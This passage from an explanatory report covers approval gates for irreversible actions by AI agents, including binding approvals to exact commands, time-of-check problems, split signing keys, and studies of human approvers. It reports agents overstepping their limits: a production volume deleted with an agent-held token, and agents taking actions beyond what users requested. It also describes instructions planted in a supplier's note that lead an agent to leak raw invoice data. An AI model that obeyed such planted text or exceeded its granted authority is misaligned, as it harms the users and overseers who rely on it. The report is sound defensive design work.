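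A hardware key is a small device that holds a secret code and uses it to sign a request, usually after a person touches it. Software cannot copy the secret, and an agent cannot touch the device. A valid signature therefore shows that somebody used the key, but not that they understood the request or that the screen displayed the request the key signed.

Physical sensors are the closest equivalent to the launch acceleration that helps arm a fuze. If an agent asks to open a valve, a pressure gauge wired directly to the gate can show whether the pipe is empty. If the reading passes through a computer that the agent controls, it becomes the kind of synthetic signal that fuze engineers distrust. Even a correct reading may not be enough to justify the action. At Goldsboro, the sensors correctly detected that the bomb was falling, but the fall was an accident. Similarly, an empty pipe does not show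 that the agent has chosen the right valve.

Out-of-band confirmation goes through a channel that the requester neither controls nor writes to. It is most useful when it reaches the people a mistake would harm. For example, the company can phone the supplier before making a large payment to a new account, or ask the finance team that prepares the tax return before deleting the database. These people often know things that no system records, so they may object to a deletion that would pass every automatic check. The contact details must come from a record that predates the request, because an agent that supplied the phone number could choose who answers.

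The table sets out the ten signals.

| Signal | What it establishes | What it shares with other signals | What defeats its independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasons or confidence | How the agent describes its choice | Everything that led to the action | The agent produces it |
| A ticket or log the agent can edit | That an entry exists | The agent's account and sources | The agent's write access |
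| A second call to the same model | That the model gives a favourable verdict when asked again | Training, lineage and usually context | Hard cases, planted text, a continued conversation |
| A model from another company | That a differently trained model finds no objection | Much of the training data, often the same documents | Common hard cases, planted text, a summary by the agent |
| A fixed rule in ordinary code | That the request meets a written requirement | The policy behind it and the data it checks | Facts from the agent, or access to edit the rule |
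| State read from the system of record | A fact at the time of reading | Servers and administrator accounts | The agent's power to change that state |
| Elapsed time | That others have had time to object | The gate's clock | Control of the clock, or a timer that starts before the exact request |
| A signature from a hardware key | That somebody used the key | The screen that displays the request | A misleading display, or a key that others can use |
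| A physical sensor | A physical condition in one place | Power, wiring and network | A reading that passes through the agent's computer |
| Out-of-band confirmation by the affected party | That the party knows of the action and accepts it | Any description that the agent wrote | Contact details or explanations from the agent |

### Independence by degrees

None of the software signals is truly independent. The rule, the log reader and the clock may all run on one cloud service, and an administrator of that service can alter all three. Fowler admitted that the safety features in fuzes are not truly independent either.

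Conditions that are only partly independent are still useful together. If two conditions each miss 1 bad request in 1,000 and are fully independent, both will miss the same request 1 time in 1,000,000. If they fail together ten times as often as that, they miss 1 in 100,000, which is still a hundredth of what either would miss alone.

The shared platform limits how low the gate's miss rate can go. Suppose a gate has three software conditions that are otherwise independent, and each misses 1 bad request in 100. Suppose also that for 1 bad request in 100,000, the source controls the platform and can satisfy all three conditions. The gate then passes about 1 bad request in 91,000, and in nearly all of those cases the source controls the platform. A fourth condition on the same platform could not bring the rate below 1 in 100,000. Adding a telephone call to the affected party instead would bring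 it to about 1 in 900,000, even if the call missed 1 bad request in 10, provided the call did not depend on the platform.

Physical and outside signals are slow and expensive, so they suit the few actions that nobody can reverse. For the database deletion, a company might require an entry on a retirement list that only the database's owner can edit, a check of the server's log and a test restore from the backup, and confirmation from the finance team. The agent can't write to any of these sources, and they don't all rely on the same document.

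The conditions still share one input, the name of the database. If the agent confuses two similar names, it may request checks on the old database and then send a command that deletes the live one. Every condition would be true of the wrong database, unless the gate ties all of them to the exact command that runs.

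## How is a gate built so that only the approved action runs?

A gate ties its conditions to one exact command by working in a fixed order. The agent writes a proposal but cannot carry it out. The gate fixes the proposal in its final form, collects evidence about it from sources the agent cannot write to, and refuses if anything is missing. If every condition holds, the gate issues a grant, a single-use, expiring permission for that exact action. The gate checks again when the grant is used.

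### The agent proposes and something else acts

At PocketOS, the agent held a token that could delete the volume. Adding a gate would have changed little, because the agent could have bypassed it and called the hosting company directly. The credential for a high-consequence action must therefore be stored where the agent cannot read it, and only the gate should be able to use it.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) applies this separation to a whole agent. Fokou, an independent researcher, wrote an open-source program that runs the agent as two main processes on the user's computer. The reasoning process cannot open files or execute commands, and it can connect only to the language model's supplier and to the other process, called the engine. The engine can do what the reasoning process cannot, but it does no planning. It receives proposed actions, checks them and runs the ones it accepts. Each time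 the program starts, the reasoning process tries several things it should be unable to do, such as writing a file, and the system shuts down if any attempt succeeds.

The engine checks actions in stages. Fixed rules come first, then a pattern matcher alongside a trained classifier, then a separate language model that is given only the action, and finally a person. An error at any stage blocks the action. An action that a fixed rule allows runs immediately, and the later stages check only what the earlier ones leave undecided. One mistaken "allow" rule is therefore enough to let through an action that should have been blocked, which contradicts Fokou's claim that an attacker would have to defeat all the stages at once. A gate for high-consequence actions would have to require every check to pass.

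Fokou tested the engine by bypassing the agent's model and sending it 280 harmful actions directly, as a completely compromised agent might. With default settings, the engine blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate actions. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280 but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. These figures are probably optimistic, because Fokou used testing to find and fill gaps in the rules, then reported results for the improved version. Blocking none of 50 legitimate actions is also compatible with a true false-refusal rate of almost 6 per cent.

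Parallax also takes a snapshot before it overwrites or deletes a file. The agent cannot alter these snapshots, which the engine keeps for up to 30 days, with a default limit of 100 snapshots. They cannot reverse an email or a payment, which Fokou would send to a person for approval. The engine remains a single point of trust, since anyone who can replace it controls the checks, the snapshots and the credentials.

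### Every path to the effect

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object. Its counterpart is the reference monitor, an idea usually traced to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is a mechanism that every relevant access must go through, that users cannot tamper with, and that is small enough for people to analyse completely. The size requirement is a good reason to keep language models out of the part of the gate that makes the final decision, though a model can still supply one of the conditions.

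The paths to deleting a database include a database command, a request to the hosting company to remove the disk, a script that runs later, and a change to the gate's own settings. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing that restricts the last of these. Its agents may edit files freely inside the user's project folders but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a write could change the agent's own permissions. Parallax leaves the script path partly open because its engine checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents, a limitation Fokou acknowledges.

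Nobody can be sure of having listed every path to deletion, so it is safer to have the database server and the hosting account reject deletion requests from every account except the gate's. A path that nobody thought of then fails by default. Administrators with emergency access can still bypass the gate, so a company has to decide who they are and make sure that no agent can use their credentials.

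### The action in its final form

"Delete the old orders database" could describe several commands, because it doesn't specify which server, which database or what happens to the backups. An approval given before someone makes those choices doesn't cover them.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presents EBL-Core, a specification for the step between proposing an action and receiving the authority to execute it. EBL-Core requires a proposal to name exactly one action, with a definite value for everything that could affect the result, before any check begins. If the agent later changes a value, that counts as a different action, and the process starts again. Wu, Zhang and colleagues work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, a company in China, and nobody has yet reported an independent implementation.

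The gate then writes the action in a standard form and computes its digest, a short string produced by a function such as SHA-256. Changing even one character of the action changes the digest, and finding two actions with the same digest is infeasible in practice. Each piece of evidence can include the digest of the action it supports, so the gate can check whether all the evidence concerns the same action.

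The standard form matters because the same action can be written in several ways. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) present a gateway they built for agents. It converts file paths to their full form, puts email addresses in lower case, and rejects any argument that the tool's definition does not list. For databases, the standard form should contain the permanent identifier that the hosting company assigns, because people can reuse a database's name for another one.

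Kodathala and colleagues explain that European payment regulations already have a similar rule. The code that authorises a remote payment is linked to its amount and payee, and changing either makes the code invalid. Software for building agents often has no equivalent. When they examined the approval steps in ten such products, they could measure whether the approved action was the one that ran in eight approval mechanisms. Three ran only what the user had approved, and one did so with an exception. In the other four, the action could change between approval and execution.

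Reusable approvals can have the same weakness. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) found that agents in production store only some of the details the user saw, so a later action can match the stored approval even if the other details have changed.

To prevent substitution, the gate keeps its own copy of the approved action and runs that copy. In the gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues, the agent returns after approval with only a reference number. If it also resends the action and the digest doesn't match that of the approved copy, nothing runs. In 27,108 scripted trials, this design stopped every attempt to substitute another action, while an approval that named no exact action allowed all of them.

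### Policies, evidence and the grant

EBL-Core divides the rules for an action between two policies. The root policy sets requirements that local teams cannot override, and the operational policy contains the rules that teams change from week to week. Each policy can forbid an action outright and impose obligations, which are facts that somebody must prove. The operational policy may add obligations but may not remove, weaken or reinterpret those in the root policy.

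If K is the root policy, P the operational policy, and Q_K and Q_P their obligations, the gate allows an action only when

- the action is complete and stays within what the user asked for,
- K and P both permit it, and
- the evidence for every obligation in Q_K ∪ Q_P is valid.

Every action allowed under K and P together would also be allowed under K alone, so a careless change to P can cause false refusals but cannot remove a protection that K requires. This holds only while K stays the same, and anyone with the authority to replace the root policy can still weaken it.

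Wu and colleagues illustrate the rules with a company that wants to transfer 7,500 units of a digital currency. The root policy caps transfers at 10,000 and requires proof that the recipient is on an approved list and that the account holds enough money. The operational policy lowers the cap to 9,000 and adds a requirement for several approvals. The transfer is below both caps, so it can proceed once valid evidence exists for all three obligations.

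Evidence for an obligation is in one of five states: valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting. The gate refuses the action unless the evidence is valid, but what the operator should do next depends on the state. Expired evidence usually needs only a new reading, while if two sources conflict, somebody needs to find out why. The gate may not fill in a missing value or pick the more convenient of two readings. When there is new evidence, the gate must make a new decision.

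A release contract records the exact action, the policy versions, the evidence, the time, the decision and the reasoning behind it. A separate component checks the contract and grants permission to act, which the contract alone does not give. An auditor can therefore use the contract to recompute the decision without being able to execute anything.

Requiring an action to stay within the user's request can block actions that ordinary permissions would allow. Oracle, the software company, describes a prototype in which a user who is allowed to read and delete a sales report asks an agent to show it. If the agent tries to delete the report, the gate blocks the deletion because the user didn't request it. A second check applies company policy, and an action must pass both. Oracle has published the reasoning behind the prototype but no test results.

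### Between the check and the act

Even when an approval is bound to an exact action, conditions can change between the check and the action. Suppose a gate confirms that an account holds enough money for a payment, but another payment leaves the balance too low before the first one runs. The first payment still matches the approval, but the reason for approving it no longer holds. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

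Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, proves that if the check and the action are separate steps, and other programs can change the relevant facts at any moment, some sequence of events will always let through an action that should no longer run. Better rules cannot prevent this, because the gate still applies them to the facts at the time of the check. The check and the action have to form one indivisible step, which engineers call atomic. A database can do this by locking a record while checking and changing it, or by accepting a change only if the record still has the version number that the gate read.

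Sending the decision to a person lengthens the time between evaluating a request and running the action. If the gate evaluates a request on Monday and a manager approves it on Thursday, the action will run under Thursday's conditions. Fernandez shows that the approval is safe only if the system rechecks those conditions in the same step that executes the action.

Agents also have this problem within their own work, since they often read something, reason for a while and then act on what they read. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tried several remedies, including combining a checking tool and an acting tool into one that runs without a pause. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the remedies together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12 to 8 per cent on a set of 66 tasks. The remaining 8 per cent is a reason to put the final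 check in the system that performs the action.

A gate cannot lock every fact that an approval depends on. For example, the finance team may discover that it still needs the records, even while the gate is stopping programs from reading the database. Making approvals expire limits this risk. As a made-up example, suppose that such a fact changes at random about once every 100 days. A week-old approval then has a 6.8 per cent chance of being out of date (1 − e^(−7/100)), while a ten-minute-old approval has a chance of about 1 in 14,400.

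EBL-Core requires the gate to recheck the conditions when the agent uses the grant, in the same indivisible step as the action. The policy versions and the recorded facts must not have changed, and the evidence must still be valid. Any change to a recorded fact cancels the grant, so designers have to choose those facts with care. If the contract for a database deletion recorded the whole server log, every new line in the log would cancel the grant. If it recorded only the time of the last read, that value would stay the same while the database was idle and change as soon as a program read from it.

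### One approval, one execution

Each grant should work only once, but Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* that crossing off each token after use isn't enough to ensure this. Suppose a user approves a transfer of $500. The gate issues a token and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost on the way back. The agent concludes that the transfer failed and requests it again. If the gate records only which tokens it has seen, it issues a new one for the same approval, and the recipient gets $1,000 even though each token was used only once.

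Agents can repeat a request in ordinary operation, without an attacker. Xu and colleagues ran 10,152 trials in which agents could not tell whether an action had worked, and the agent proposed the same action again in 39.8 per cent of them. The rate was 58 per cent after a lost confirmation and 46 per cent after a timeout. The researchers created the uncertainty deliberately, so these rates do not show how often agents repeat actions in everyday use. A gate that tracked only tokens issued a new token for every repeated request.

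A gate can stop one approval from running an action twice by recording that the approval has been used. It gives the action a reference number before the first attempt and uses the same number for every retry. The receiving system must recognise the number and return the earlier result instead of acting again. With both parts in place, Xu and colleagues found no duplicates, even when they killed and restarted the gate's processes at various points. If the receiving system ignores the number, the gate can limit how often it approves the action but not how often the action takes effect.

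In EBL-Core, a grant begins as issued and ends as consumed, expired or revoked, and can never return to the issued state. Wu and colleagues tested this with a small program for the payment example. The program gave the expected decision on all 34 fixed test inputs and the expected result in all 15 checks that altered, reused or revoked contracts and grants. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use one grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, they sent one request to use a grant and another to revoke it at the same time, and no action ran after a revocation.

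These tests show that the specification is precise enough to program. They provide little evidence about a working gate, because the program kept its grants in the memory of a single computer, where one lock was enough to put the requests in order. A company would need the same result across several servers that can lose contact with one another. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that EBL-Core cannot establish that the recorded request matches what the person wanted, that the evidence is true, that every path goes through the gate, or that the executing system carries out the action faithfully.

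### Splitting the key

An ordinary gate is a program that checks conditions and then uses a secret key, so anyone who controls the program can use the key without the checks. Splitting the key among several holders prevents any one program from using it alone.

As a toy example, let the secret be 17 and let all sums wrap around at 100. Three holders receive 42, 88 and 87, which add up to 217, or 17 after wrapping. Anyone with two of the numbers knows nothing about the secret, because each of the 100 possible values of the third would give a different secret.

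The holders never need to bring their shares together. In RSA, a widely used signature method, the signature on a digest m is m^d, calculated with a form of arithmetic that wraps around at a large public number. The secret key is d. If d = d₁ + d₂ + d₃, then

m^d = m^d₁ × m^d₂ × m^d₃.

Each holder uses its own share to compute one factor of the signature, and anyone can multiply the three factors together. The database server needs only the matching public key to verify the signature, and it carries out a deletion only if the signature is valid.

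Each holder checks one condition before contributing its share. One might read the server's log, another might test the backup, and the finance team might keep the third share on a hardware key. If any holder declines, the server has no valid signature to accept. The rule that all the conditions must hold therefore no longer depends on code that an administrator could edit.

Some versions of the method need only two of three holders, so an action can still run when one is unavailable. If each holder is available 99 per cent of the time, all three are available 97 per cent of the time and at least two 99.97 per cent. But when each holder checks a different condition, a two-of-three rule lets an action run with one condition unmet. If each holder wrongly approves 1 bad request in 100, independently of the others, requiring all three lets through 1 in a million, and requiring two lets through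 about 1 in 3,400. For a gate, it is better to require every share and keep a protected spare copy of each.

A split key still needs the other parts of the design. A signature stays mathematically valid forever, so the signed message must include an expiry time and a reference number, and the server must keep a record of the numbers it has received. The server must also recheck any fact that may have changed since the holders signed. Three holders that run under one cloud administrator's account are not independent, because that administrator can control all three. An administrator who can remove the server's disk can bypass the signature check.

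### Deleting the old database

The agent that manages the company's servers now proposes to delete the old orders database. Wu and colleagues have not built a version of EBL-Core for infrastructure changes, but they outline what it should cover, including the exact target, a permitted time window, readiness to undo the change, and any changes to the system since the decision. The table applies their outline to this deletion, with invented time limits.

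| Condition | Who supplies the evidence | How long it stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has listed this database for retirement | The retirement list, which only the owner can edit | Until the owner removes the entry |
| No program has read the database for 40 days | The server's log, which the gate reads with its own credentials | Must hold at the moment of deletion |
| A backup on other storage can be restored | A restore service that loads the backup onto an empty server and compares the contents | 24 hours, and only if nobody has written to the database since the backup |
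| The finance team accepts the deletion | A named person in finance, whom the gate contacts through the company directory | Seven days |
| The time is within working hours | The gate's clock | Must hold at the moment of deletion |

The first four conditions belong to the root policy. The infrastructure team added the last one in its operational policy, so that people are at work if something breaks. The team can add more conditions, but it cannot drop the restore test, even when storage runs short.

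On Monday the agent submits the proposal. The gate replaces the database's name with its permanent identifier, records that the backups must be kept, and computes the digest. The account that will carry out the deletion has no access to the backup storage, so a mistake like the one at PocketOS could not destroy both the database and its backups. The gate then requests the evidence, and finance accepts on Tuesday.

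By ten o'clock on Wednesday, the restore test result is 25 hours old and has expired, so the gate blocks the action. The agent cannot supply a newer result itself, but the restore service reruns the test and the gate checks the conditions again. Finance does not need to accept again, because its earlier acceptance carries the same digest and is still within its seven-day limit. All five conditions now hold, so the gate issues a grant that lasts ten minutes.

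Three minutes later, a quarterly reporting program reads the old database. When the agent presents the grant, the gate closes the database to every other account so nothing can read it between the check and the deletion. It then compares the time of the last read with the time in the release contract. The two times differ, so the gate reopens the database, cancels the grant and reports the reason. The owner learns that a program still depends on the old records, and the 40 days start again.

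If no program had read the database, the gate would have sent the deletion request with its reference number. If the confirmation is lost, the gate can safely repeat the request, because the server will recognise the number and report that the database has been deleted. The gate also uses any delay the hosting company offers before deletion becomes permanent.

The design also guards against confusing two similar names. If the agent collects approvals for the old database and then sends a command for the live one, the digests differ and the command does not run. If it proposes the live database from the start, the gate gathers evidence about that database, and the log shows thousands of reads that day.

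An error in the retirement list is harder to catch. Suppose the owner entered the wrong identifier, one belonging to an archive that the company opens once a year to prepare its tax return. The log shows no reads, the backup restores correctly, and the clock is right. Only the finance team can still stop the deletion, and only if the person who answers recognises what the archive contains.

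## Does a human approval count as an independent condition?

The finance team's approval was the only protection left for the wrongly listed tax archive. Many companies rely on a person in this way for all their dangerous actions. Whether that person's approval is an independent condition depends on where their knowledge comes from and how much of it they use before approving.

There is a good case for counting a human approval as an independent condition. An accountant and a language model learned different things in different ways, so they should seldom miss the same bad request. Ghanem cites evidence from images that researchers altered to fool a classifier. These images can fool other classifiers almost completely, but they measurably affect people only when people have very little time to look, and even then the effect is much smaller.

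A person can question the gate's rule, such as whether 40 days without being read is a sensible test for records that matter once a year. People can also be held accountable for what they approve, and knowing this makes them more careful. And if an attacker has corrupted the models, every check that runs on them is suspect, so something outside those models must have the power to stop the system.

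Ghanem concedes that none of this requires a person to approve individual actions. Someone can own the policy, answer for it and have the power to shut the system off without seeing any requests. An approval adds protection only if the approver catches bad requests that the other conditions miss.

### What a second person protects against

Under the two-person rule in US nuclear forces, nobody may work alone on a weapon or its controls. Both people must be authorised, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile launch centre, two officers turn switches that are too far apart for one person to reach both.

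Banks call their version dual control. Two employees may each know half of a vault's combination, or one may enter a large payment and another release it. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, and a colleague may notice if a clerk types an extra zero by mistake.

Both practices protect against one mistaken or malicious person, but they protect much less against a misunderstanding that two people share. If a forged letter announces that a supplier has changed banks, and both employees check the payment against that letter, the payment passes both checks. An agent's summary can similarly mislead two approvers who both rely on it.

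### What the approver sees

A person who reads only the agent's summary is judging the agent's account of the action. Showing the command instead removes the agent's wording but may tell the approver very little. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on one line.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an approval prompt for running a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports of file incidents involving agents. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without any approval prompt.

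Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much better people judge approval requests when given more information, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

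Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, using one of four screens.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
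| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the full log more than doubled the time per decision. Rearranging the facts may also have helped. The adjusted estimate is a 7.9-percentage-point reduction in unsafe approvals, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 requests with each of the two fullest screens.

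Hossain and colleagues also let the software behind the screen block actions by itself, which cut unsafe outcomes with one agent from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. The two tests measured different things, so they don't prove that the software is better than people at stopping unsafe actions. But they suggest that a company should turn any fact it can record reliably into an automatic condition, and ask the approver only about questions it can't settle from its records.

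### Approving out of habit

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Parasuraman and Manzey, whose work Ghanem summarises, found that the accompanying loss of vigilance affected experts as well as novices and resisted training and instruction. This loss is worse when the machine is more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people caught more failures as the automation became less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

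*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in a study of 36 people who used a coding agent to write short programs. Some of the agent's programs contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The participants knew these checks covered only basic functions, but they failed to fix 43 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Better Python programmers caught more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

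An approver's confidence is therefore weak evidence that they checked anything. The time they spent is better evidence, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though they probably spent some of the extra time on repairs.

Much of the published data on real approvals comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic gave a figure of 97 per cent. A careful user would also approve most of these requests, because most are for safe, routine commands. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, so they are willing to refuse when asked about the work as a whole. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against reading repeated approval as growing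 trust, since it may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic analysis in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That approach is sensible for code edits, which users can undo, but stepping in after a payment or a deletion is too late.

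Anthropic also measured whether people notice a dangerous request. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these, or 13.6 per cent, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have borne the consequences of a mistake.

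The same figures show how much a person would have added to the automated check. The check let through 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. With both conditions in place, 110 commands would have run instead of 116. The coincident-failure ratio is

(110/1,053) / ((910/1,053) × (116/1,053)) ≈ 1.1,

which looks close to independence. But the testers missed so many commands that the ratio could not have exceeded 1.16. They refused 15 per cent of the commands that the check caught and 5 per cent of those it missed, so the commands that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Different training did not give them different blind spots here.

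### When the second checker knows the answer

In many hospitals, a second nurse has to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, sent observers to watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. They classed a check as primed if the first nurse shared information that might influence the second, and as independent if not.

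The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses complied for more than nine in ten, but only 36 of their checks were independent, while 3,296 were primed. Required double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 0.89 times those without a double-check, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

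The interval is compatible with a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error, so the study does not prove that primed checks are useless. It also included only 36 independent checks, too few to show that they work. Nurses voluntarily double-checked another 416 doses, and the odds of an error for these were 0.71 times as high as for doses they did not double-check. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check already has a doubt, and both nurses check more carefully. But Westbrook and colleagues did not assign the checks at random, so the doses or the nurses may have differed in other ways.

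*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors. Most of the studies in that review either did not define independent checking or did not examine whether nurses did it. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, an independent check requires the second nurse to compare the prepared medicine with the original order before looking at the first nurse's result.

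### Making an approval independent

A gate can use the nurses' procedure by asking for the approver's judgement before showing what the agent or any other check concluded. Ghanem cites work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people relied less on a machine's wrong answers when the design made them form a view first. In the database example, the question "Do you approve deleting this unused archive?" already includes the conclusion that the archive is unused. The gate could instead ask the finance team what the archive contains and when they will next need it.

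The evidence for hiding the first result is mixed. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to search images resembling mammograms for a hidden letter. In one experiment, the second inspector could not see the first inspector's findings. In the other, the second inspector saw accurate marks for the first three-quarters of the images but none for the last quarter, which still contained letters. In that last quarter, pairs found 70 per cent of the letters when the second inspector had worked blind throughout, and 67 per cent when the second inspector had grown used to the marks.

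Cymek describes earlier research in which participants had other tasks to do at the same time. Second checkers who saw a reliable partner's results checked much less and missed more, while those who could not see the results did not reduce their checking. An approver in a finance department usually has other work too, so the earlier results are probably the better guide.

The approver also needs a source of facts other than the agent. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its automated reviewer sees an action, because the agent might otherwise talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The same precaution makes sense for human approvers, who also need a way to investigate further. For the archive, a read-only view of a few records would let the finance team recognise last year's tax files, whatever the database is called.

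Airport security keeps its staff alert by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags. Cymek explains that people often miss targets that rarely appear, and the fakes make targets more common. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a similar test for people who approve an agent's actions. The company sends them proposals that contain a serious error, counts how many they catch, and blocks the action even if they approve it. The paper also recommends recording how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If they approve as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states.

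The alertness may not last. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when a task without errors came in between. These counts are small, but if the pattern holds, a planted error every three months would measure an approver's attention without doing much to maintain it.

Asking for approval less often should also help, since refusals fell so far after 50 prompts in Anthropic's test. But a modest reduction in prompts may not help at all. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

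People who had to approve every action let through 40.3 per cent of the seven excessive actions. People in another group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, which allowed it, required the agent to ask, or forbade it. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group approved 66.8 per cent of the excessive actions that reached them. Overall, the share of excessive actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with the rules than when people approved every action. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions until the agent was already working.

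It is unclear why they approved more. Yan assigned some late recruits only to the group with rules, so the groups may have differed from the start. Also, nobody saw enough prompts to become as tired as Anthropic's testers. The result is still a reason not to ask people to decide later what they could have decided in advance. If a company never wants an agent to delete backups, it should forbid the action instead of adding an approval step.

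### Two approvers and one screen

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the screen misdescribes 5 per cent of bad requests so badly that nobody relying on it could see the problem. Each approver independently misses 10 per cent of the rest. The share of bad requests that gets through is then:

- one approver: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5 per cent
- two approvers at the same screen: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1² = 6.0 per cent
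- three approvers at the same screen: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ = 5.1 per cent
- two approvers with separate sources that mislead independently: 0.145² = 2.1 per cent

A second person at the same screen catches mistakes the first makes through inattention, but not a false display, and a third person adds almost nothing. In the Bybit theft of 2025, several signers approved the transaction because the display was false.

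Real pairs may not gain even this much, since each person can leave the checking to the other. Cymek cites two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than people working alone. In Cymek's own experiment with visible marks, however, pairs found on average 6.1 of the nine letters in the last quarter, while people working alone found 3.2. The company therefore has to measure how much the second person adds in the setting where it wants to rely on them.

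For the archive, the gate could send separate approval requests to the database's owner and the finance team, without showing either the other's answer. The owner would check which programs still have access, and finance would check its calendar of tax and audit deadlines. This would protect the company much more than having two managers approve the action based on the agent's summary.

### Rules that require people

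The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as one that matches a face in a crowd to a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

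The rule does not yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed it a few days before that date. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include remote biometric identification. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the delay covers the sections of the Act containing Article 14.

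The word "separately" matters most in this rule. If two officers review a match together with the system's confidence score on the screen, they both see the score and each other's reactions. They can't judge before the system does, because they are verifying its match, but each could compare the two photographs alone and record an answer before seeing the score.

Several governments have also promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using them. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

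These are political statements with no agreed way to verify them, and they do not specify what the human must know. In the United States, the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. The two-person rule covers only the crews who carry out the order. A president who relied on an AI system's report of an incoming attack would still satisfy a promise of human control over the decision. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision, while the US and allied commitments of 2022 also cover the actions that inform it.

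## How have interlocks been bypassed or failed?

In many well-documented accidents, someone had removed or bypassed the interlocks, or several safeguards depended on the same faulty thing, but the interlocks themselves had not broken.

### Hardware replaced by software

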